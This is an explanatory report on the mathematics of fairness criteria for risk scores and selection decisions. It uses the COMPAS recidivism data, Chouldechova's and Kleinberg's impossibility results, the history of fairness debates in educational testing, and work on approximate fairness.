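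The two kinds of percentage are easy to mix up, and ProPublica did so twice. In its answer to Northpointe, it wrote that 45% of "black, higher risk defendants" were misclassified. The correct figure for that group is 37%, because 45% is the share of non-rearrested Black defendants who had been rated higher risk. A later ProPublica article reported that white defendants with low scores were far more likely to face new charges than Black defendants with similarly low scores. ProPublica's own table shows the opposite, with rates of 29% for low-scoring white defendants and 35% for low-scoring Black defendants. White defendants who were rearrested were, however, more likely than rearrested Black defendants to have had a low score.

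The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that such a system might be unbiased "from the perspective of the sentencer" but biased from a defendant's perspective. The judge needs the predictive value, while a defendant who is not going to reoffend cares about the false positive rate.

### An error in ProPublica's data

Some of the figures in this dispute are wrong, although nobody seems to have noticed for three years. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the number of defendants by assessment date and found a sharp drop. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 had been followed for two years. ProPublica rightly dropped those people if they had no new arrest, but it kept them if they had one. As a result, the data wrongly included 998 people, all of them reoffenders.

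| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Negative predictive value | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |

The mistake did not change the false positive rate, which is a share of the people who were not rearrested, because it added no one to that group. It barely changed the false negative rate because the 998 extra people had much the same scores as the other reoffenders. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds.

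The corrected data slightly weaken Northpointe's defence, because the gap in positive predictive value grows from 3.8 to 6.0 percentage points. By a standard test for comparing two proportions, the published gap just misses significance at the 5% level, while the corrected gap is significant at the 1% level. "About equal" is still reasonable next to a gap of 21 points in false positive rates, but it is less accurate than it seemed in 2016. This report uses the published figures from here on, because Chouldechova and most other researchers worked with them, and the mathematics does not depend on which set is right.

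### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova analysed the same 6,150 defendants and showed that the imbalance in error rates was no accident of how Northpointe had built the score. The argument needs only the four cells of the confusion matrix. Take a group of n people with base rate p, and write TPR, FPR and PPV for the true positive rate, the false positive rate and the positive predictive value. Then

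true positives = n × p × TPR

false positives = n × (1 − p) × FPR.

Of the people who receive the positive decision, a share PPV are true positives and the rest are false positives. The ratio of false to true positives is therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing the second line above by the first gives the same ratio in another form:

[(1 − p) × FPR] / [p × TPR] = (1 − PPV)/PPV.

Solving for the false positive rate gives Chouldechova's identity:

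FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

The factor p/(1 − p) is the odds of a positive outcome in the group. For Black defendants in ProPublica's table, the right-hand side is 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720, or 44.8%. For white defendants it is 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523, or 23.5%. Both necessarily match the rates computed directly from the counts, because the identity only rearranges four numbers.

Suppose now that two groups have different base rates but the same positive predictive value and the same true positive rate. Two of the three factors on the right are equal and the odds are not, so the false positive rates have to differ, in exactly the ratio of the odds. In the running example the base rates are 50% and 20%. If the employer wants a predictive value of 80% and a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, then

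group a: FPR = (0.5/0.5) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 20%

group b: FPR = (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 5%.

At a predictive value of 80%, the software selects one unqualified person for every four qualified people. In group a it selects 400 qualified people, so it also selects 100 of the 500 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of 20%. In group b it selects 160 qualified people, so it also selects 40 of the 800 unqualified ones, a false positive rate of only 5%.

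The employer can equalize any two of the three quantities, but the difference in base rates then makes the third differ between the groups.

| Equal in both groups | What differs | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV of 80%, TPR of 80% | False positive rate | 20% | 5% |
| TPR of 80%, FPR of 20% | Positive predictive value | 80% | 50% |
| PPV of 80%, FPR of 5% | True positive rate | 20% | 80% |

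The second row describes the software in the running example. The last row is arithmetically possible but hard to defend, because the employer would have to turn away 400 of the 500 qualified people in group a. Other combinations are impossible. With a predictive value of 80%, the false positive rate in group b cannot exceed 6.25% even if the employer selects every qualified person there, so it cannot reach group a's 20%.

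### How much of the COMPAS gap the base rates explain

The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. By the identity, this ratio is the product of 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher true positive rate for Black defendants, and 0.85 from their slightly higher predictive value. If COMPAS had had the same predictive value and true positive rate for both groups, the ratio would still have been 1.63. The base rates therefore account for a large part of the gap but do not determine its exact size. Other cutoffs could have narrowed the gap in false positive rates while widening the gap in another measure.

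ProPublica also argued that COMPAS labelled too many Black defendants and too few white defendants as higher-risk. It gave that label to 59% of Black defendants, although only 51% were rearrested, and to 35% of white defendants, although 39% were. This is a real defect, and we can use the identity to estimate how much fixing it would narrow the gap in false positive rates. If the number of people labelled higher-risk equals the number later rearrested, the true positive rate equals the predictive value, because both divide the true positives by the same total. If both were 61% in each group, the false positive rates would be 41% for Black defendants and 25% for white defendants, which leaves about three quarters of the original gap.

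Chouldechova also tried the opposite adjustment, reinterpreting the scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. According to ProPublica, the predictive value stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. This is close to the 70% that the identity gives if Black defendants have the white defendants' error rates. A judge would therefore have reason to take the new label more seriously for a Black defendant than for a white one.

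The same data contain an example of this second situation. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an excerpt from the textbook *Elements of Data Science*, repeats the analysis for men and women, whose base rates differ by about as much as those of Black and white defendants.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 47.3% | 35.7% |
| False positive rate | 32.4% | 32.1% |
| False negative rate | 37.1% | 39.2% |
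| Positive predictive value | 63.5% | 51.3% |
| Negative predictive value | 67.0% | 75.7% |

COMPAS is almost perfectly fair to women by ProPublica's standard but clearly unfair to them by Northpointe's, since nearly half of the women labeled higher-risk were not rearrested. Matching the predictive values would require a cutoff of about 3.4 for men and 6.8 for women. The false positive rates would then be 39% for men and 9% for women, and the software would miss 74% of the women who reoffend. So in the same county, COMPAS fails a different criterion depending on which groups one compares. Anyone who thinks that either equal error rates or equal predictive values are enough to decide whether it is fair by race has to explain why the same criterion is not enough for sex.

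Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, use invented numbers to isolate the effect of the base rate. They start with 1,000 women on parole, half of whom fail, and a tool that misclassifies 40% of the failures and 40% of the successes. For the men, they double the number who fail and change nothing else. Both error rates stay at 40%, but 25% of the predictions of failure and 57% of the predictions of success are wrong for men, compared with 40% of each for women.

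They then adjust the tool so that it misses only 20% of the men who fail. Predictions of success are now wrong 40% of the time for both sexes. But the false negative rates no longer match, and predictions of failure are still twice as likely to be wrong for women as for men.

### A tool with no false positives

Groups with unequal base rates can have equal error rates and equal positive predictive values only if the predictive value is 100%. The factor (1 − PPV)/PPV in the identity is then zero, so the false positive rate is zero whatever the base rate is. For example, the employer's software would meet both criteria if it selected 80% of the qualified people in each group and nobody who is unqualified.

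| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, selected | 400 | 160 |
| Qualified, rejected | 100 | 40 |
| Unqualified, rejected | 500 | 800 |
| Positive predictive value | 100% | 100% |
| Negative predictive value | 500/600 = 83% | 800/840 = 95% |

This software satisfies both equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the base rates differ and it makes 140 mistakes. It does not satisfy sufficiency, which for decisions also requires equal negative predictive values. A rejected applicant has a 17% chance of being qualified in group a and a 5% chance in group b, so an employer looking for overlooked talent would do better to search among the rejected members of group a.

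In the opposite case, the software selects every qualified person along with some unqualified ones. Its negative predictive value is 100% in both groups, but its positive predictive values differ. When base rates differ, all four rates can match only if the software is right about everybody or wrong about everybody.

Tools with no false positives are rare in practice. Even among defendants whom COMPAS rated 8 or above, about a quarter were not rearrested.

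### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg and colleagues, who had set out to repair COMPAS, proved that the conflict also holds for the scores themselves, before any cutoff divides them into two labels. Critics of ProPublica therefore could not blame the conflict on the cutoff. Kleinberg told ProPublica that the group had hoped to reduce false findings while keeping the predictive value, but that work on the Broward County data convinced them nobody could.

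The theorem concerns a score with three properties: calibration within groups, balance for the positive class and balance for the negative class. Balance means that people with the same outcome have the same average score in both groups. If a score has all three properties, either the two groups have the same base rate or the score predicts every outcome perfectly.

The proof takes five steps, assuming that each group contains people with both outcomes.

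1. Take the people in one group who have the score v. By calibration, a share v of them are positives, so their scores add up to the number of positives among them. For example, 100 people with a score of 0.6 have a total score of 60, and 60 of them are positives. Adding up over all scores, the group's total score equals its number of positives. Dividing by the size of the group, its average score equals its base rate p.
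2. Let y be the average score of the group's positives and x the average score of its negatives. The positives make up a share p of the group and the negatives a share 1 − p, so the group's average score is p·y + (1 − p)·x. Combined with the first step, this gives p = p·y + (1 − p)·x, or x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y).
3. By the two balance conditions, x and y are the same in both groups. Therefore [p_a/(1 − p_a)] × (1 − y) = [p_b/(1 − p_b)] × (1 − y), where p_a and p_b are the base rates of groups a and b.
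4. If the base rates differ, the odds differ too, and the two sides can be equal only if 1 − y = 0. So y = 1, and by the equation in step 2, x = 0.
5. No score is above 1 or below 0. An average of 1 therefore means that every positive has a score of exactly 1, and an average of 0 means that every negative has a score of exactly 0.

The equation in the second step closely resembles Chouldechova's identity. In both, the odds p/(1 − p) relate a tool's mistakes about negatives to how it treats positives, so this relationship differs between groups with different odds.

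In the running example, the equation becomes x = 1 − y for group a and x = (1 − y)/4 for group b. On a graph of x against y, these are straight lines that cross only where y = 1 and x = 0. A calibrated score places each group on its own line. A score that gives everyone their group's base rate p places the group at one end of its line, where x = y = p. As the score becomes more informative, the group moves along the line towards the crossing point.

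The employer's two-valued score from the discussion of equal error rates, which was 0.8 for some applicants and 0.05 for the rest, is an intermediate case. It is calibrated in both groups. Qualified people average 0.77 in group a and 0.65 in group b, and unqualified people average 0.23 and about 0.09. Suppose the employer gathers better information about group b until its qualified members also average 0.77. If the score stays calibrated, the average for unqualified people in group b has to fall to about 0.06, further from group a's 0.23. The better information helps qualified people in group b and lets the employer correctly reject more of the unqualified ones, but it widens one of the two gaps that the balance conditions are meant to close.

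The theorem concerns average scores, so it does not rule out equal error rates for decisions based on a calibrated score. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) makes this point. Suppose the original software in the running example gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2 in group a and of 0.5 and about 0.06 in group b, and the employer selects everyone above 0.4. The scores are calibrated within each group, and the decisions have a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both. But the scores are not balanced, because qualified people average 0.68 in group a and 0.41 in group b. The predictive values of the decisions also differ, at 80% in group a and 50% in group b.

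### Equal base rates and perfect prediction

If the two groups have the same base rate, their lines on the graph coincide, and any point on the shared line satisfies all three conditions. Kleinberg and colleagues give the simplest case, in which everyone's score equals the base rate. This score meets the conditions but is useless for telling people apart. A more informative score can also meet them, but only if it distinguishes qualified from unqualified people equally well in both groups, which equal base rates don't guarantee. In an earlier example, half of group a scored 0.8 and half 0.2, while half of group b scored 0.6 and half 0.4. Both base rates were 50% and the scores were calibrated, yet qualified people averaged 0.68 in group a and 0.52 in group b.

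The base rate in the theorem is the rate of the recorded outcome, which in Broward County is rearrest. The conflict therefore arises from the difference in rearrest rates between groups, whether or not arrests are a good measure of crime.

Perfect prediction is the other exception, and it depends more on the information available than on the method. If two people have identical features and only one of them will reoffend, no rule based on those features can reliably give one a score of 1 and the other a score of 0. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore define perfect prediction as the case where the features determine everyone's outcome. COMPAS is far from this, with an AUC of about 0.7, where 1 would be perfect.

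### Why human judges face the same conflict

Neither proof depends on how anyone arrived at the scores or decisions. Chouldechova's identity starts from the counts of true and false positives and negatives, and the decisions of a judge who relies on experience alone can be counted in the same way. Kleinberg and colleagues state that their result applies equally to "a system of human decision-makers".

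Suppose a county stops using COMPAS and relies on careful, even-handed judges. In each group, 70% of the defendants they consider dangerous would reoffend, and they recognize half of the future reoffenders. With the base rates that ProPublica published, among defendants who would not reoffend, the judges would wrongly consider 23% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants dangerous, so ProPublica's criticism of the software would apply to them too.

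Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* describes a study in which participants in an online survey read a defendant's age, sex and criminal history and predicted whether that person would reoffend. They were right 63% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. Both the participants and COMPAS had false positive rates close to 40% for Black defendants and lower rates for white defendants. The study confirms that the imbalance can appear without software, but it is weak evidence about what happens in court because the participants presumably had little or no experience of criminal justice.

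Flores and colleagues feared that ProPublica's article would lead policymakers to think risk scores are worse than the human judgement they replace. The theorems partly support them, because unequal error rates alone are no reason to prefer judges. Judges' predictions would also have unequal error rates if they were equally reliable for both groups. Whether the gap would be larger or smaller under judges is an empirical question, and it is hard to answer because when a judge keeps someone in jail, no one can find out whether that person would have reoffended.

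## Why equal selection rates conflict with the other two criteria

When base rates differ, a perfect predictor satisfies separation and sufficiency but violates independence, because its selection rates equal the base rates. Better predictions therefore cannot reconcile equal selection rates with the other criteria. If base rates differ, independence rules out sufficiency, and for a yes-or-no outcome it is compatible with separation only if the predictions are unrelated to the outcome.

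### Independence and sufficiency

Suppose a score satisfies both independence and sufficiency. Independence means that each score is equally common in the two groups. Sufficiency means that people with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to. A group's base rate, the share of its members who are qualified, is the average of the chances of being qualified at each score, weighted by how common that score is. The two base rates must therefore be equal. For example, if 40% of each group score high, and 70% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers are qualified, then 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40% of each group is qualified.

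The formal proof uses the contraction rule for conditional independence. If A ⊥ R and A ⊥ Y | R, then A ⊥ (R, Y), which means that the score and the outcome together reveal nothing about the group. Lean Machine Learning's *Conditional independence*, part of a project to write machine-learning theory in a language for computer-checked proofs, derives the rule in two steps:

1. By sufficiency, someone who already knows a person's score learns nothing more about the group from the outcome, so P(A | R, Y) = P(A | R).
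2. By independence, the score reveals nothing about the group either, so P(A | R) = P(A).

Together these give P(A | R, Y) = P(A). If group membership is independent of the score and the outcome together, it is also independent of the outcome alone, so the base rates are equal. The proof doesn't require Y to have only two values, so it also covers outcomes such as college grades. There is no exception for useless scores. If everyone gets the same score, independence holds, but sufficiency fails because 50% of the people with that score in group a are qualified, compared with 20% in group b.

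In the running example, suppose the employer still selects 500 people from group a, 400 of them qualified, and raises the number it selects from group b to 500. Group b has only 200 qualified people, so at most 40% of those selected from it can be qualified, compared with 80% in group a. The employer could lower group a's share to 40% by selecting 200 qualified and 300 unqualified people from it. But then 300 of the 500 people it rejects from group a would be qualified, while none of the 500 it rejects from group b would be.

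Predictive parity alone is compatible with equal selection rates, because it depends only on the people who are selected. An employer that selects 200 qualified people from each group and nobody else has a selection rate of 20% and a positive predictive value of 100% in both groups. The difference in base rates then appears only among the rejected, of whom 37.5% are qualified in group a and none in group b.

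### Independence and separation

Write p for a group's base rate. The employer selects a share TPR of its qualified members and a share FPR of the rest, so

selection rate = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR).

Under separation, TPR and FPR are the same in both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

difference in selection rates = (p_a − p_b) × (TPR − FPR).

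In the running example this is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, the 18-point gap between 50% and 32%.

The product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. When base rates differ, equal selection rates therefore require TPR = FPR, so the employer selects qualified and unqualified people at the same rate, which is no better than selecting at random. For a score, the same argument applies at every threshold, so qualified and unqualified people must have the same distribution of scores.

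The factor TPR − FPR measures how well the software distinguishes qualified people from unqualified ones. It ranges from 0 for a lottery to 1 for a perfect predictor. If the employer improves the software so that the true positive rate rises from 80% to 90% and the false positive rate falls from 20% to 10% in both groups, the gap in selection rates grows from 18 to 24 percentage points. With these base rates, software that satisfies separation can pass the four-fifths rule only if qualified people are at most twice as likely to be selected as unqualified ones. For example, true and false positive rates of 80% and 40% give selection rates of 60% and 48%, a ratio of exactly 0.8.

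An employer that requires only equal true positive rates, known as equal opportunity, can also have equal selection rates. It could keep its 160 qualified selections from group b and select 180 more unqualified people from that group, for a total of 500 selections. The true positive rate would stay at 80% in both groups, but the false positive rate in group b would rise from 20% to 42.5%. Unqualified people in group b would then be more than twice as likely to get the job as unqualified people in group a.

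### An exception with three outcome classes

The conflict with separation can disappear when the outcome has more than two values. Suppose the employer grades people as weak, adequate or strong, and the software selects them with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively, regardless of group. Each group has 1,200 applicants.

| | Group a | Selected | Group b | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 400 | 80 | 300 | 60 |
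| Adequate | 400 | 200 | 600 | 300 |
| Strong | 400 | 320 | 300 | 240 |
| All | 1,200 | 600 | 1,200 | 600 |

The decisions satisfy separation, because people with the same grade have the same chance of being selected in both groups. They also satisfy independence, because the selection rate is 50% in both. Both criteria hold even though the software is useful and the grades are distributed differently, with shares of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3 in group a and 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in group b.

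With two outcomes, a single number describes how a group's outcomes are distributed, and any change in that number changes the selection rate as long as the software is informative. With three outcomes, changes in the distribution can offset each other and leave the selection rate the same. Group b has 100 fewer strong applicants than group a, which reduces its selections by 80, and 100 fewer weak applicants, which reduces them by another 20. It also has 200 more adequate applicants, which adds 100 selections, so the two groups have equal selection rates.

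This balance would fail if the software selected adequate applicants with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5, because the selection rates would then be 53% in group a and 55% in group b. It also depends on how the employer records outcomes. If the employer counts adequate and strong applicants together as qualified, the original decisions have a true positive rate of 65% in group a and 60% in group b, so they no longer satisfy separation. Sufficiency fails with either way of recording outcomes, as the contraction rule requires. With three grades, 53% of the people selected from group a are strong, compared with 40% of those selected from group b.

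### One equation for all three conflicts

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, derive the conflict between each pair of criteria from one equation. For a yes-or-no decision, it extends the formula for the gap in selection rates to groups whose error rates differ:

difference in selection rates = p_a × (TPR_a − TPR_b) + (1 − p_a) × (FPR_a − FPR_b) + (p_a − p_b) × (TPR_b − FPR_b).

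The terms multiplied by p_a and 1 − p_a compare people in different groups who have the same outcome. The remaining term is the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the selection rates of qualified and unqualified people in group b, called the predictive signal. The equation follows from writing each group's selection rate as p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR and subtracting.

The same equation holds for average scores, with the average scores of qualified and unqualified people in place of TPR and FPR. One can convert a score that satisfies sufficiency into one that is calibrated within groups, whose average in each group is the base rate, so the left side of the equation becomes p_a − p_b. Independence makes the left side zero, and separation removes both comparisons of people with the same outcome. Combining any two criteria leaves very little:

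| Criteria | What remains of the equation | Scores that satisfy both if base rates differ |
|---|---|---|
| Independence and separation | 0 = base-rate gap × signal | Useless ones |
| Separation and sufficiency | Base-rate gap = base-rate gap × signal | Perfect ones |
| Independence and sufficiency | 0 = base-rate gap | None |

In the second row, the signal must be 1, which only a perfect score achieves. For independence and separation, the equation must hold at every threshold, because a score with equal averages can still be useful.

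The gap in selection rates between the groups has two parts, one from predictive signal and one from differences in how the groups are treated among people with the same outcome. Matsui Smola and Smola compare the gap to a budget that a designer divides between the two, but the comparison is loose because the parts can have opposite signs. In the example with 500 selections from each group and equal true positive rates, the signal term is 0.3 × (0.80 − 0.425) = 0.1125, and the difference in false positive rates contributes 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.425) = −0.1125. The selection rates match only because the employer favours unqualified people in group b over those in group a. Any informative system that equalizes selection rates has to do something similar when base rates differ, and critics and defenders of equal selection rates disagree about whether that is a wrong or a remedy.

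The equation can also split an observed gap into its parts. In ProPublica's published data, the share of defendants whom COMPAS labelled higher-risk was 24 points larger among Black defendants than among white defendants. With Black defendants as group a, the difference in true positive rates contributes 10.2 points, the difference in false positive rates contributes 10.4, and the base-rate gap times the signal contributes 3.5 (the parts are rounded). Those 3.5 points are the gap that would have remained if both groups had had the white defendants' error rates.

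How much of a disparity the base rates "explain" depends on which criterion one assumes the tool should have met. The earlier calculation, which attributed a large part of the gap in false positive rates to base rates, held the predictive value and the true positive rate equal across groups. This one holds both error rates equal, so the two results don't contradict each other. The equation only relates these rates arithmetically, and one can't infer the cause of a disparity from it.

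### The same conflicts in educational testing

Psychometricians looking for an alternative to Cleary's version of sufficiency had found most of these conflicts by the mid-1970s. Thorndike's 1971 rule, which makes each group's selections proportional to the number who would succeed, conflicts with equal selection rates. In the running example, employers following it would select five people from group a for every two from group b. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Thorndike wrote that a definition based on individuals' predicted performance and one based on the distribution of performance in each group "will always be in conflict".

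In the same year, Darlington wrote Cleary's criterion and three other definitions as requirements on the correlation between group and test score, so that they could be compared. The table shows what each requires if the correlation between group and performance is 0.2 and the correlation between test score and performance is 0.4, 0.8 or 1.

| Darlington's definition | Closest criterion | Test at 0.4 | Test at 0.8 | Test at 1 |
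|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Group–performance correlation ÷ score–performance correlation | Sufficiency | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| (2) Group–performance correlation | Thorndike's rule | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| (3) Group–performance correlation × score–performance correlation | Separation | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| (4) Zero | Independence | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Darlington proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions are incompatible unless the test predicts performance perfectly or performance is uncorrelated with group. As the test improves, definitions (1) to (3) converge on 0.2, but definition (4) stays at zero. The formulas also reproduce the conflicts with independence. Definition (4) agrees with definition (3) only if the test does not predict performance at all or the groups perform equally well, and with definition (1) only if the groups perform equally well.

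Correlations capture only part of what the modern criteria require. Hutchinson and Mitchell note that definitions (1), (3) and (4) match sufficiency, separation and independence only if the variables have a joint normal distribution, which is strictly impossible when one of the variables is membership in one of two groups. Darlington called Thorndike's rule a midpoint between definitions (1) and (3) but warned that "a compromise may end up satisfying nobody". Darlington preferred to decide openly how much extra predicted performance would make a majority applicant as desirable as a minority applicant, and to select on that basis.

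In *Bias in Selection* (1973), Nancy Cole argued that applicants who would succeed if selected deserve the same chance of selection whatever their group. Hardt and colleagues called this criterion "equal opportunity" in machine learning more than four decades later. Cole objected that Cleary's approach penalizes groups whose performance is hard to predict. If a test predicts performance poorly for a group, its members' predicted scores stay close to the group's average, so they need a higher test score to reach a demanding cutoff. Cole also noticed that her proposal satisfies Darlington's definition (3), and so provides a separate reason for accepting that definition.

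Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick completed the list in 1976. They considered equal true positive and true negative rates together, which is equalized odds, and equal positive and negative predictive values together, which is sufficiency for decisions. They rejected both pairs, arguing that they require unusual circumstances. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, Petersen and Novick's reasoning was partly wrong, because they claimed that equalized odds requires equal base rates. The software in the running example satisfies equalized odds even though the base rates differ.

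They also showed that, if the base rates differ, Thorndike's rule can hold for both selections and rejections only if each group's selection rate s equals its base rate p. This is because s/p and (1 − s)/(1 − p) must each be the same in both groups. The employer therefore has to select 50% of group a and 20% of group b.

### Why the debate faded

Petersen and Novick's article led a special issue of the *Journal of Educational Measurement* in March 1976. Research on mathematical definitions of fair testing nearly stopped soon afterwards. Hutchinson and Mitchell attribute this largely to the competing definitions and the lack of a clear way to choose between them. Several participants had concluded that the choice was about values. Robert Linn wrote in 1976 that "values are implicit in the models" and needed to be discussed explicitly, and John Hunter and Frank Schmidt traced the definitions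 to rival ethical positions such as individualism and proportional representation. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace parity between groups with maximizing expected utility, counting reduced disadvantage as a benefit. In 2001, Cole called the results of the research "ultimately disappointing".

Test developers turned to the narrower problem of finding biased questions. Under differential item functioning, a question is unbiased if people of equal ability are equally likely to answer it correctly, whatever their group. This is separation applied to a single question. It is practical because developers can use the total test score to measure ability, but for the same reason it can miss a bias that affects every question equally.

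The US Employment Service put equal selection rates into practice. In 1981, with no public debate, it began to report each person's test result as a percentile within their own ethnic group. These percentiles have the same distribution in every group, so they satisfy independence. If the groups differ in job performance, the percentiles cannot also satisfy sufficiency, and an employer would have reason to expect different performance from people in different groups with the same percentile. The practice, known as race-norming, had become highly controversial by the mid-1980s, and Congress banned it in the Civil Rights Act of 1991.

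## How much fairness on several criteria is possible in practice

The theorems rule out exact equality on several criteria at once, but few regulators demand exact equality. The four-fifths rule, for instance, allows a group's selection rate to be up to 20% below that of the group with the highest rate. How much the theorems matter in practice depends on how small the gaps between groups can be on several criteria at once.

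### What a tolerance of five points allows

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which calibration within groups and the two balance conditions only have to hold to within an error ε. A score can meet all three relaxed conditions only if the groups' base rates are within f(ε) of each other or prediction is nearly perfect, meaning that people with a positive outcome have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in each group. Here f is a continuous function, and f(ε) shrinks to 0 as ε does.

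The theorem does not specify f, so it gives no guidance about any particular tolerance. If f(0.05) were 0.06, an employer who tolerated gaps of 5 points would gain almost nothing. If f(0.05) were 1, the theorem would exclude nothing at that tolerance.

Matsui Smola and Smola supply explicit constants. For a score that is calibrated within groups, their equation reads, in the terms of the hiring example,

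p_b × (gap among the qualified) + (1 − p_b) × (gap among the unqualified) = (p_a − p_b) × (1 − signal).

Each gap is group a's average score minus group b's among people with the same outcome. The signal is again the difference between the average scores of qualified and unqualified people, here in group a. The employer's score, which is either 0.8 or 0.05, has gaps of 12 and about 14 points and a signal of 0.54, so both sides equal 0.138.

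If neither gap may exceed 5 points, the left side is at most 0.05, which sets a minimum for the signal.

| Base-rate gap | Smallest signal a calibrated score needs |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 0 |
| 10 points | 0.50 |
| 20 points | 0.75 |
| 30 points | 0.83 |

Real tools can fall far short of these values. Suppose a court used ProPublica's published counts to turn COMPAS's high-risk and low-risk labels into calibrated scores, 0.63 and 0.35 for Black defendants and 0.59 and 0.29 for white defendants. The signal would be only about 0.08, and the gap between the two groups' average scores would be 10 points among people who were rearrested and 12 points among the rest. Bringing both gaps within 5 points would require a signal of 0.59.

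Relaxing calibration as well makes the conditions easier to meet, sometimes even with useless predictions. If the base rates are 50% and 40%, a score of 0.45 for everybody is within 5 points of both and perfectly balanced. But the employer can't use it to distinguish between applicants, so an auditor who accepts approximate fairness also has to check that the predictions are useful.

### Lists of people that pass three criteria at once

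Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that the impossibility theorems restrict practitioners much less than most researchers assume, because practitioners are content with small gaps between groups in false positive rates, false negative rates and positive predictive values.

Their only exact formula uses accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, instead of predictive value. If each measure may differ by up to γ between groups and the base rates differ by g, then a share 4γ/g − 4γ²/g² of all combinations of error rates meets the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 points and a base-rate gap of 20 points, that share is 75%. But accuracy and the two error rates can even be exactly equal across groups. In the running example, both error rates are 20% and accuracy is 80% in each group, although the base rates differ by 30 points.

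For predictive values, a computer count of the combinations of whole percentages that pass rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. With a tolerance of 5 points, many combinations passed as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. These counts include all arithmetically possible combinations, even those that no available score could reach.

They then used five datasets: Ukrainian school-leaving exams, Portuguese school records, Taiwanese credit data, a diabetes questionnaire from Bangladesh and a US census survey. These gave 32 pairs of an outcome and a protected attribute. For each pair, an optimization program searched for a list of people that met all three criteria, with the share of people selected set at various levels. To imitate an imperfect model, 30% of the people on each list had to be false positives. The tolerance was now a ratio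 between 0.8 and 1.2, because a tolerance of 5 percentage points would accept a false positive rate of 0.2% in one group and 4% in another.

The program found a suitable list at every share in 15 of the 32 pairs, at only some shares in 14, and at no share in the other three.

| Outcome and groups | Base rates | Ratio of the odds | Shares selected that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, US women and men | 36%, 47% | 1.6 | All |
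| Travel time, four US racial groups | 49% to 69% | 2.4 | 5% to 55% |
| Ukrainian exam, women and men | 4%, 11% | 2.7 | None |
| German exam, urban and rural students | 9%, 27% | 3.9 | None |
| Diabetes, men and women | 45%, 90% | 11 | 5% to 10% |

Bell and colleagues conclude that the criteria are easier to meet when base rates are close to each other and close to 50%. Chouldechova's identity explains both findings, because it depends on the ratio between the groups' odds, and at low base rates a gap of a few percentage points produces a large ratio. Apart from diabetes, the three pairs without a solution have the three largest odds ratios of the 32. The diabetes result is less encouraging than it looks. Because 90% of women had the positive outcome, the women on any list that met the requirements had to be less likely to have it than women chosen at random.

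Selecting fewer people also made the criteria easier to meet. Bell and colleagues attribute this to the higher predictive value at the top of a ranking, but in the experiment the predictive value was the same whatever share of people was selected. Arithmetic explains the result better. Suppose the employer in the running example has 100 jobs and gives 40 to people from group a, 28 of them qualified, and 60 to people from group b, 42 of them qualified.

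| Measure | Group a | Group b | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 70% | 1.00 |
| False positive rate | 2.4% | 2.25% | 0.94 |
| False negative rate | 94.4% | 79% | 0.84 |
| True positive rate | 5.6% | 21% | 3.75 |

The list passes all three tests despite a base-rate gap of 30 points. An employer that selects few people turns away most qualified applicants in both groups, so both false negative rates are near 100% and their ratio is near 1. Yet a qualified person in group b is almost four times as likely to get a job as one in group a.

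The program also knew everyone's outcome when it compiled the lists, so the results do not show that a trained model could produce such lists. Bell and colleagues say the next step is to find such a model. They cite earlier work by Kit Rodolfa and others, who trained models for four public-policy problems and equalized only one criterion, the false negative rate, without lowering the overall predictive value.

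All of this weakens the common conclusion that an organization must choose one criterion and ignore the rest. The theorems still hold, because every list obeys Chouldechova's identity, but where the groups' odds are similar, the gaps on all three measures may be small enough to accept.

### Keeping calibration and equalizing one kind of error

Pleiss and colleagues show that an organization that insists on calibration can sometimes also equalize one kind of error across groups. They measure each group's error as a weighted sum of two quantities: the average score of its negatives, and the amount by which the average score of its positives falls short of 1. The weights can include either quantity alone or both.

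The method leaves scores unchanged for the group with the higher cost. It withholds information about the other group by replacing the scores of a randomly chosen fraction of its members with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated, and increasing the fraction raises this group's cost until it matches the other's.

With the scores of 0.8 and 0.05, qualified people average 0.77 in group a and 0.65 in group b. If the employer gives a score of 0.5 to a random four ninths of group a, the average for its qualified members falls to 0.65, the same as in group b. But the average for its unqualified members rises from 0.23 to 0.35, compared with about 0.09 in group b, so the gap between the groups' unqualified members grows from 14 to 26 points.

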